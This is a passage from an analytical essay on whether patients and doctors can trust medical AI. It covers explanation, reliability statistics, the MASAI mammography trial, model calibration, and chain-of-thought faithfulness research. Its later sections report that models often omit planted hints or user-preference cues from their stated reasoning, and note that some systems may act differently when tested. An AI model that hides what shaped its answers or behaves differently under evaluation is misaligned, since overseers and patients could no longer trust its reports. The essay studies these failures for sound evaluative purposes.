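London also warned that explanations can mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved this theory. A surgeon in those years could have given Mary a clear, sincere and wrong explanation of why she needed the operation. This seems to me London's best point, because it shows that trial results can deserve more confidence than the theories doctors use to explain them.

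Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor who doesn't understand a blood test can usually find an expert who does, whereas nobody understands a black-box network. That doesn't distinguish the network from drugs such as lithium, whose workings nobody understands either, so they add another difference. A doctor can still tell patients the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in a drug's trials, how researchers tested it, and how large the effect was. But a network might rely on a baffling mixture of hundreds of variables, such as education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

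This reply compares the wrong things. The age and sex of trial participants are facts about how researchers tested lithium, and researchers can report the same facts about tests of a program. The network's baffling variables are more like lithium's unknown effects on the brain. Bjerring and Busch also stipulate that it is almost impossible to validate their network's predictions in a controlled experiment. London wanted doctors to use a program only for tasks on which researchers had validated it, so he could object to this network too.

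A better reply is that a lithium trial tests one treatment, so it shows whether lithium helps people with that condition. A program may recommend different treatments to different people. Suppose that in a trial of 1,000 women, those whose doctors followed the network lived longer on average, but the network recommended removing both breasts for only 12 of them. The trial supports following the network in general, but it gives very little evidence about whether those 12 women needed the operation. An explanation might help if it pointed to something about them that doctors could investigate separately. A larger trial of women like Mary would also help.

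Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What an explanation is for

Whether a hearer needs an explanation depends on what she wants to do with it. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, complains that the aims of explanation tools are often unclear, even though an explanation usually has to suit a particular audience. The paper adds that the focus on explanation has led people to neglect justification. An explanation of the scan reader's output identifies what made the program return "malignant", while a justification gives someone a reason to think the nodule is malignant.

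Suppose the program learned from a hospital that sent its sickest patients to an old scanner, which produced grainy images. It labelled our patient's nodule malignant mainly because her image was grainy. An explanation that reported this would be faithful, but it would give her good reason to doubt the program and almost no reason to think she has cancer, especially if her own hospital uses an old scanner for everyone.

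The language model's paragraph about the nodule's ragged edge would have the opposite fault. If the edge is ragged, the paragraph gives her radiologist a good reason to suspect cancer, but it is unfaithful because the program responded to the grain instead. The radiologist should take the edge seriously but not expect the program to respond to ragged edges in other patients.

Explanations can also be faithful but too vague to use. Holm describes an "interpretability gap" in heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. A map might correctly highlight the nodule without showing whether its edge, size or brightness mattered. A radiologist will probably assume that the program used the features she would have used.

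The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the program, so nobody would need the program. But an explanation can be faithful without being complete. Holm mentions the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. An explanation of the scan reader could also leave out thousands of minor influences, as long as it didn't cite the edge when the grain made the difference.

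People want explanations for at least five purposes, which require different things:

- **Judging whether a claim is true.** The explanation must support the conclusion, and the hearer, or someone she trusts, must be able to check it. It doesn't have to be faithful, as with the proof that a mathematician checks line by line. Faithfulness matters more when the hearer can't check the reasons and wants to know whether the program is working properly. Even then, as Lack and colleagues point out, an explanation can be faithful to a wrong answer.
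- **Understanding the subject.** A medical student may already believe that the nodule is malignant and want to know why tumours often have ragged edges. She needs a true account of tumours that she can follow and connect with what she knows. How the program reached its answer doesn't matter to her.
- **Contesting a decision.** The explanation must identify what the decision really depended on and what would have changed it.
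- **Consenting to a treatment.** Mary needs to know why surgery ranks above the hormonal treatment in particular, in terms she can relate to her own life. The explanation should be faithful, because she may use it to work out whether the figures apply to her. If her doctor blamed the low score on biology when it was really due to patients stopping the treatment, she might reject an option that would suit her.
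- **Learning to make better judgements.** The explanation should point a doctor to something she had missed and can investigate. If it is also faithful, the program's accuracy gives her some reason to think that this factor is worth investigating.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives an example of why faithfulness matters for contesting decisions. A manager rejects a proposal to improve an organisation's technical infrastructure, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about how the changes would affect the manager's own role. If money is short, that is still a good justification for the decision, but an employee who raised the money would be refused again.

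Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that doctors can learn from programs whose workings they can understand. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and a program recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, finds that the patient's ethnic group has a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. They also cite research on cardiac arrest patients in which a program's predictions for one group were associated with creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Researchers then developed a new score, which included creatinine, to help decide whom to treat.

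Lim and colleagues limit their argument to explanations that closely match how the program works. They treat doctors' learning as a benefit that hospitals should weigh against others, such as accuracy, and don't claim that it makes explanations necessary. This seems right, since a hospital that rejected a more accurate program so that its doctors could learn more would have to justify the extra mistakes to its patients.

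### Whether people meet the same standard

Human experts can't fully explain their judgements either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. A loan officer may favour an applicant who is well dressed, and people often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. A judge has to give reasons for a sentence but isn't expected to explain what happened in their brain.

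Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three levels of explanation, which account for behaviour by physics, by how something's parts work together, or by beliefs and desires. If a woman stays home on Saturday night because she is saving to buy a house, that is usually all her friends need to know, and a description of her neurons would only confuse them. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI decisions should be similarly simple. They criticise a House of Lords committee for proposing to delay the use of neural networks in decisions that substantially affect people's lives until the networks can generate full explanations.

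Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people might apply a double standard because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that opaque AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it equally acceptable. Human brains evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so people have a fair idea of what to expect from each other. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals, so they might discriminate in new ways nobody knows to look for. Hill also mentions the fear that an AI system might follow its instructions in a disastrous way no human would choose.

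Hill is right that unfamiliar errors call for more caution. A tired radiologist may miss a tumour, but a program might make errors she wouldn't, such as mistaking a seagull for a toaster. That caution need not mean requiring explanations, because testing a program on many unusual scans might reveal its strange errors sooner. Hill himself warns that plausible explanations could hide what a system is doing. His argument therefore supports demanding faithful explanations or more thorough tests, but not the everyday reasons that people offer each other.

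Everyday reasons are useful partly because they help us predict what people will do. If the woman is really saving for a house, she will probably turn down an expensive holiday too. A program's stated reasons should also help us predict what it will do before we treat them like hers. If the scan reader's explanation cites a ragged edge, smoothing that edge in the image should make the program less likely to answer "malignant". Experiments are needed to find out how often people's and AI systems' stated reasons pass such tests.

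### Why a willing explainer can fail

An honest expert who knows the real reasons may still fail to convey them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search through a network of concepts. The explainer knows a set of concepts, including the one she wants to explain, and the listener already understands some of the others. The explainer tries one concept at a time until she finds one the listener understands, then uses it to introduce the new idea. For example, an engineer might explain a program that combines many decision trees by comparing it to getting several second opinions. A doctor would understand this comparison immediately, but the engineer might not think of it in the time they have.

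In the simplest version, every concept is linked to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order. The expected number of attempts is:

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

If the explainer knows 300 concepts and the listener shares 2 of them, an explanation takes 100 attempts on average. With 9 shared concepts it takes 30, and with 29 it takes 10. Each extra shared concept saves fewer attempts than the one before. Truong and colleagues infer that explanation becomes much easier above a critical mass of shared knowledge, but their formula has no such threshold.

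Attempts take time, and each failure is evidence that the two people share less than they hoped. Suppose they start out considering every amount of overlap equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success. If it fails, the next has a 1 in 3 chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 1 in 4 chance. If an explanation is worth ten minutes of their time and each attempt takes a minute, they should give up after nine failures at the latest, because the next attempt has only a 1 in 11 chance. But if they actually share 2 of the 300 concepts, there is about a 94% chance that the first nine attempts will miss both. Two honest, rational people can therefore give up before finding an explanation that would have worked.

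Truong and colleagues consider these conditions ideal, but real explainers have an important advantage over the one in the model, because a good teacher or a chatbot can ask what the listener already knows. The model also implies that explaining is harder for people who know more, but only if the number of concepts they share with the listener stays the same. An explainer with 600 concepts, 19 of them shared, would need 30 attempts on average, just like one with 300 concepts and 9 shared. The model shows that a willing explainer can fail, but not that this happens often enough to make trust inevitable.

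It also covers only whether the listener can follow an explanation. She accepts any chain of ideas that starts from something she understands, and a false explanation can start there too. Truong and colleagues worry that language models will produce convincing but spurious explanations, and that people who come to trust them will stop asking for genuine ones. They recommend that AI systems earn trust in particular fields through reliable track records that people can verify independently, much as calculators have.

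## Does past accuracy support the next answer?

A calculator that has added thousands of pairs of numbers correctly will almost certainly add the next pair correctly too. The scan-reading program's record is harder to use because the program may be better at some kinds of scan than others, so the patient has to decide which of its past results are relevant to her scan.

### One answer, many accuracy rates

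Process reliabilism faces a version of this difficulty called the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman raise in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. The process that produces a belief belongs to many kinds at once. In an example from PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism*, someone believes he is looking at a computer. He formed this belief by seeing, by seeing in good conditions, and by seeing in good conditions at that very place and time. Some of these kinds may lead to the truth more often than others, so a reliabilist has to say which kind's reliability matters.

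Suppose the scan reader catches 95% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy patients, and a hospital uses it to screen 10,000 people, 1% of whom have cancer.

| Program's report | Have cancer | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malignant" | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| "Benign" | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |

The program is right about 9,005 people, or 90%. But only 95 of its 1,085 "malignant" reports are true, which is about 9%. A patient who believes a "malignant" report is relying on a program that is usually right, even though this kind of report is usually wrong. Whether her belief is justified depends on which of the two rates we use to judge it.

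The 9% is the better guide, since she knows the program reported "malignant". If she knows more, she can narrow the description further. Perhaps she had the scan because she was coughing up blood, and 30% of patients with that symptom have cancer. If the program is as good with these patients as with others, then for every 1,000 of them it returns 285 true "malignant" reports and 70 false ones, so about 80% of its "malignant" reports are true.

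However, a kind of report can be defined too narrowly. Only one report fits the description "this program's report on this patient at 10:14 on Tuesday". If that one report is true, its kind is right 100% of the time, and every lucky guess would be justified for the same reason. Conee and Feldman therefore want a principled rule for choosing the relevant kind of process, one that gives sensible verdicts.

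AI makes it harder to find such a rule. The scan reader would do terribly on most possible images, including holiday photographs and X-rays of dogs, but this shouldn't worry a patient whose scan is of the usual type. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman argues that describing the process more finely does not solve this problem, and proposes measuring reliability over a restricted range instead. This seems right, although someone still has to decide how closely the scans in that range must resemble the patient's.

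*The specificity of the generality problem* argues that some theories escape the problem, including those on which justification depends on a person's evidence. Such a theory has an advantage here, because the patient's evidence determines which descriptions to use. She should take account of the word on the screen, her symptoms and whatever else she knows. But few past patients will match her on all of that. If the hospital has done biopsies on only 12 people who match her in every respect she can think of, and 8 had cancer, her best estimate is 67%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%. A broader group would give her a more precise estimate, but the people in it would be less like her.

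This is the reference class problem, and Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can overcome it in specific settings. If so, a network may be good at working out which earlier patients a new one resembles. The patient would still need to know how often the network is right about people like her.

### What a test can establish

Suppose testers choose 300 scans at random from those a hospital will see, and the program gets all of them right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be:

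0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A program with a 1% error rate would have just under a 5% chance of getting 300 scans in a row right, and a worse program would have a lower chance. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At the same confidence, *n* correct answers in a row show that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, so the testers would need about 30,000 to show that it was below 1 in 10,000. If the program got one scan wrong, they would need about 475 scans, instead of 300, to show that its error rate was below 1%.

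The 95% is how often the test would catch a bad program. If a hundred companies each submitted a program with a 1% error rate, about five would get perfect scores, and a hospital that heard only about those five would be too confident in them.

A low overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. If 1% of the people scanned have cancer, a program that always returned "benign" would have an error rate of only 1%. A random sample of 300 scans would include about three cancers, and a program that caught just 37% of cancers would have a 5% chance of catching all three. To show that a program misses fewer than 1% of cancers, testers would need to run it on about 300 scans of people with cancer and find no misses. To find that many cancers, they would have to screen about 30,000 people or search archived scans.

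None of this applies to scans that differ from the test scans. If all 300 test scans came from adults, the program could still be wrong about every child. To extend the result to children, a doctor needs another reason to think the program will work on them, and Durán's reliability indicators might provide one.

### Changed conditions and hidden updates

A program's accuracy can change even if the program stays the same. Suppose it is correct on 99% of clear scans and 80% of unclear ones, and 90% of scans are clear. Its overall accuracy is about 97%. If doctors start consulting it only when they are unsure, it will receive mostly unclear scans and its accuracy will fall towards 80%. A new scanner, or patients with different illnesses, could have a similar effect.

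Developers update programs partly to keep up with such changes, but then the old record belongs to a different program. Users often can't tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour, a problem known as update opacity. They may not even notice that they are using a new system. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of a comparison in *Humanity's First Exam* because requests for it had started going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

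In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's breast screening programme. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. The old version, 1.7, gave a 10 to 642 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new version, 2.1, gave a 10 to 689. The new version was clearly better overall, but it gave lower scores to 11 cancers that the old version had scored 10. Two radiologists had independently found three of those 11 suspicious.

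The results are more striking for the 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed in the two years after a screening that had not found them. The new version raised 23 of them to a score of 10 and lowered 24 that had scored 10 before. Someone who looked only at the totals would miss this, because the old version gave a 10 to 90 of the cancers and the new version to 89. A radiologist who had spent years learning when to trust the old version would have to relearn some of this. Developers could help by publishing how often a new version's answers differ from the old one's, as well as the change in overall accuracy.

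Some AI systems may also behave differently when there are signs of testing, so even an up-to-date test may be a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use.

### Whether an accurate answer was lucky

A doctor might have good evidence that a system is reliable and still not know that its output is true, according to Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. In their example, an opaque AI system predicts a patient's risk that breast cancer will return. They argue as follows:

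1. Someone who is merely lucky to have a true belief doesn't have knowledge, so a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false.
2. The system might be malfunctioning, and the doctor can't see how it works or check whether its output is correct. The stakes are also high.
3. So, relative to the doctor's perspective, his belief could easily be false.
4. So he doesn't know, even if the system is right.

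Step 1 is plausible. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier doesn't know the time, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes later.

But someone who glances at a working clock seems to know the time, even though she couldn't tell at a glance if the clock had stopped. If the doctor's system is working and rarely fails, his belief is safe in the ordinary sense, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Schmidt and colleagues therefore rely on a special version of this safety condition, Safety*, and apply it relative to the doctor's own perspective.

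But the doctor's perspective includes his evidence that the system is reliable. If he knows that it malfunctions in 1 case in 1,000, then a malfunction is possible but very unlikely from his perspective. His belief could "easily" be false only if every error he can't detect counts as one that could easily happen. By that standard, a patient wouldn't learn much from her radiologist, and the doctor wouldn't know a patient's potassium level from a laboratory report, because he can't detect a swapped blood sample.

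A doctor can repeat a blood test the same afternoon, but may have to wait years to find out whether a cancer returns. Defenders of the argument could point to this difference, which is important but has little to do with opacity. The doctor would have to wait just as long if the prediction came from a simple formula based on the patient's age and the size of the tumour. With the formula, though, he could redo the arithmetic and notice a malfunction. Opacity makes malfunctions harder to notice, but a hospital can reduce this problem by running the system every morning on old cases with known outcomes.

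The high stakes are better understood as a reason for the doctor to want more confidence before he acts. A 97% chance of being right may be enough for choosing which leaflet to hand out but too low for deciding to operate. His exact conclusion also matters. If the system gives a 20% risk and he concludes that the cancer won't return, he will be wrong one time in five even if its estimates are perfectly accurate. If he concludes only that the risk is about 20%, he may be right even if the cancer returns.

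*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) also appeals to luck, using the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through competence and succeeding by luck. It argues that language models which act correctly but explain their actions wrongly are accurate only by luck. But accuracy without a correct explanation need not be luck. A chick sorter with a completely mistaken theory of how she sorts chicks would still be right thousands of times in a row, and luck can't explain that.

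Even if Schmidt and colleagues are right about knowledge, people might still gain justified beliefs by taking an AI system's word, because a belief can be justified without being knowledge.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence about a scan reader in use comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other, the AI system Transpara sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

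| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to check that AI support didn't lead to many more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This ruled out the researchers' limit of a 20% increase, but it didn't establish a decrease. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates this evidence by reporting that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

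Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years. Chance may explain part of the gap, but some of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for longer than two years, perhaps for life. Finding those raises the share of cancers found at screening without reducing the number of interval cancers.

A woman whom the radiologists called back would want to know what share of the women called back had cancer. In the AI group, the radiologists called back about 1,130 women. Roughly 790 of them, or about 1.5% of the healthy women in the group, had a false alarm, so about 30% of those called back had cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the share in other programmes with AI support was 33.6% in Denmark and 17.9% in Germany, in both cases higher than without AI. A woman in Germany who relied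 on the Danish figure would think herself almost twice as likely to have cancer as the German figure suggests.

Averaging results across studies doesn't solve this problem. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI with two other prospective studies and found that AI raised the cancer detection rate by 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. It advises against using this figure because the studies tested different uses of AI. One study replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and another, in Korea, gave AI support to radiologists reading alone.

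MASAI is therefore good evidence for using Transpara as the Swedish radiologists did. It is much weaker evidence for a program whose one-word reports go straight to patients, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The trial also used only one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. The trial tested Transpara 1.7, but by the time the final results appeared in January 2026, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for over a year.

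### Confidence and consistency in language models

Patients would have less trouble choosing between accuracy rates if a source gave a trustworthy probability with each answer. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Language models have been poorly calibrated on hard questions. Scale AI's May 2026 results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, give calibration errors of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This error is roughly the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. GPT-5.4 Pro got 44% of the questions right, so if it had stated 82% confidence every time, its error would have been 38 points. Calibration has improved since the exam was new, when most models had errors above 70%, and developers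 have released stronger models since May. The exam's makers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so a model whose confidence was about right for ordinary questions would look overconfident on these.

A source's confidence can be well calibrated overall but misleading on a particular subject. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, half about chemistry and half about local buses. If 48 of the chemistry answers and 32 of the bus answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is right 96% of the time about chemistry and only 64% of the time about buses.

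Users also judge a chatbot's confidence by its wording. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the wrong answers they examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't examine correct answers in the same way, so these figures don't show whether expressed doubt is a sign of error.

Kelly and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models get easy questions right every time. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, each of which at least one model had failed during the writing. One question, for example, is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They put every question to 18 models six times and estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but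 they would get all 16 answers right for only 86% of the groups on average.

Some drop is inevitable, because it is harder to be right sixteen times than once. In fact the drop was smaller than one might expect. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If every try had carried the same independent risk of error, its chance of getting all 16 right would have been:

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

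The actual figure was 92.4%, higher than 70% because the model's errors were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. It got nearly all the others right every time. Its accuracy of 97.8% therefore understates its reliability on most questions and greatly overstates it on a few. Asking it a second time would rarely have exposed a mistake, because it tended to repeat its errors.

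A user would struggle to predict which questions those are. When one of the best 12 models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six tries. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. Across all the models, 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three. Someone who had tried a model on those three would have had good reason to trust its answer to the fourth, which would probably have been wrong.

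Individual people got 91% of the groups' original questions right, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person. But people did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and logic, whereas the models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. This fits Hill's warning about unfamiliar errors, so a user can't safely judge how likely a model is to be right from how easy the question seems to her.

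### What would settle the question

Past accuracy is good evidence about the next answer if the program is unchanged and the next question comes from the same source as the test questions. The disagreement is about how good the evidence remains when either condition fails. Researchers could test this by predicting a program's accuracy before measuring it. For example, they could use a cancer-detection program's record at twenty hospitals to predict, with 95% margins of error, what share of its "malignant" reports will be correct at ten others. They would make a separate prediction for each age group and type of scanner, with enough cancers in each group to keep the margins narrow, and repeat the test after the next update.

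If about 95% of the predictions were correct, a patient at yet another hospital would have good reason to rely on the program's record. If the predictions failed only for certain scanners or after updates, hospitals would know when to start a new record. If they failed often and without a pattern, the record would be good evidence only for the version and hospitals that produced it, and patients elsewhere would need another reason to believe the program.

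## Are the reasons an AI system states the reasons it used?

If a hospital has no relevant record for a program, a patient might hope to judge the program's answer by the reasons it gives. The scan reader gives none, but a language model can write pages of them. Its chain of thought is the text it writes as working before or alongside its answer, and a user can also ask for an explanation afterwards. Anyone who knows the subject can check whether these reasons are good, but researchers have to experiment on the model to find out whether they produced the answer.

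Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, list three properties of faithful stated reasoning. It is sufficient if a reader could predict the answer from it. It is complete if nothing in the question affects the answer except through the reasoning. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer. Suppose a chatbot reads the patient's file, writes a paragraph about the nodule's ragged edge and concludes "malignant". The paragraph is sufficient, since any reader would expect that conclusion. But it is incomplete if a note in the file saying that her doctor suspects cancer also affected the answer, and unnecessary if the chatbot would have concluded "malignant" without it.

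Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, add that the reasoning should be sound, though they accept that a model can report bad reasoning faithfully. By their count, 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on the written steps as a guide to how a model works, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the test used a prompt in which the correct option in every example had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers but left out the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and measured how often models that followed a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7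 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Later models vary widely in how often their working acknowledges what changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 downloadable models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the working acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend partly on how cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

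A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress what they have recognised. That is a strong reading, since a short final answer leaves out most of the working. Still, a patient who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

The test can also make a model look less faithful than it is. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 20 would have switched if the researchers had asked again without the hint. A model that mentioned the hint in all 80 cases where it made a difference would score only 80%. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a method of training for faithfulness, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly. Its hints point to wrong answers, which the model is unlikely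 to reach by guessing.

Real influences are often less obvious than a planted answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues to a user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the clues indicated the user's politics. They appeared either in the user's message or in material, such as emails, that a software tool had apparently fetched. Some versions summarised the preference, while others left the model to infer it from raw emails or browsing history. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

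All 15 models less often recorded that a user's preference had shaped their answer when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool rather than a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. So if a patient writes that she dreads surgery, a chatbot's written reasoning is more likely to record that this shaped its advice than if the chatbot finds the same fact in her old emails.

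The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Answers matched the planted preference only about half the time, and because each topic had two opposed preferences, some matches were probably coincidental. If the models used fetched material less, they also had less to report.

### Silence and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's failure to mention a hint may show only that its written reasoning is incomplete, since any readable text has to leave out nearly all of a model's calculations.

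To test this, they had models produce many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention the hint. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, this was close to 90% when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion. They infer that many of the silent chains were merely incomplete. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be:

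1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

They reply that a model that is faithful only at random would not show a steady rise with more chains, but any rate of mention above zero would produce one. The patient reads only one chain, so the relevant figure for her is closer to 13%. The counts are also unreliable, because the language model that judged the chains was right only 36% of the time when it flagged a mention, and it missed more than two-thirds of the real ones.

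Their other experiment is more persuasive. They took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention it, and placed them after the same question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more probable, so the written steps had carried some of the hint's influence and were not just an explanation added after the model had chosen its answer.

On this account, the chain of reasoning affects the answer, but that may not help the patient. Suppose her file says that her doctor thinks the nodule is harmless, and the chatbot cites the nodule's small size and slow growth but omits its ragged edge. Those reasons may really lead to the answer "benign", even though the doctor's opinion determined which reasons appeared. If she counts the chatbot as an independent second opinion, she is partly counting her doctor twice. Omitting an influence she needs to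 know about can therefore matter as much as a false statement.

### Changing the written steps

Researchers can also interfere with the working itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7 or inserting a confident falsehood, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google:

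| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Corrupted steps that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair because the mathematics questions received wrong numbers and the others received false statements, so Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations. False statements in school mathematics led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. A Llama model showed the same pattern, but in a small model trained for reasoning, fewer errors led to wrong answers on all kinds of question.

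They conclude that a model's answer depends on its written steps for hard questions but not for easy ones. The claim about easy questions needs some care, since a model can recover from a corrupted step either by ignoring it or by noticing the mistake, and a model that notices the mistake is using its written steps. They had a language model sort the recoveries, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions it was given. Two people who checked a sample of 500 cases sided more often with the "ignoring" classification, which supports the conclusion.

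On hard questions, the experiment shows that the written reasoning affects the answer, but not that it describes everything that influences the answer. A patient with a puzzling illness has more reason to read this reasoning than one with an obvious illness, because the answer depends on it more. For the same reason, an error in it is more likely to end up in her diagnosis.

Even then, she may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen models 50 times from each point in a solution to estimate the probability that the models would reach the original answer. The paper calls a step consequential if it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. One of these remarks changed nothing, while the other led the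 model to a wrong sign and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues found that only 1.8% of steps in their main comparison were consequential. They then asked other language models to identify those steps by reading the text. Even after special training, these models did badly on correct solutions. Only 8% to 16% of the steps they rated most important were consequential, when the best achievable figure was about 72%. On incorrect solutions, the figure was 55% to 60%, which was close to the best achievable. The study did not test human readers, who might do better.

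A step can be inconsequential in this sense and still be necessary. A clerk who adds long columns of figures on paper might almost always get the right total. No single line changes her odds, because she would have written a similar line on any other attempt, but she could not do the sum without the paper. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example from logic. So their finding that larger models are likely to succeed from the first step doesn't show that the models already have the answer.

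They applied their measure to one Qwen model's answers to 100 moral disputes, with and without a hint about who was at fault. Without the hint, 58% of the answers contained at least one consequential step, but only 15% did when the hint was included. A chain of thought can therefore mention a hint, and so pass the usual test, even when none of its steps measurably affects the answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

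The remaining approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) identified patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that stood for recognisable ideas, and traced how they affected one another as the model worked on tasks such as adding 36 and 59.

The model used two methods at once. One estimated the total at around 92. The other found the last digit using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. To check that the memorised fact determined the last digit, the researchers used a task in which the same pattern helped the model complete the year of a journal volume. When they replaced it with the pattern for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

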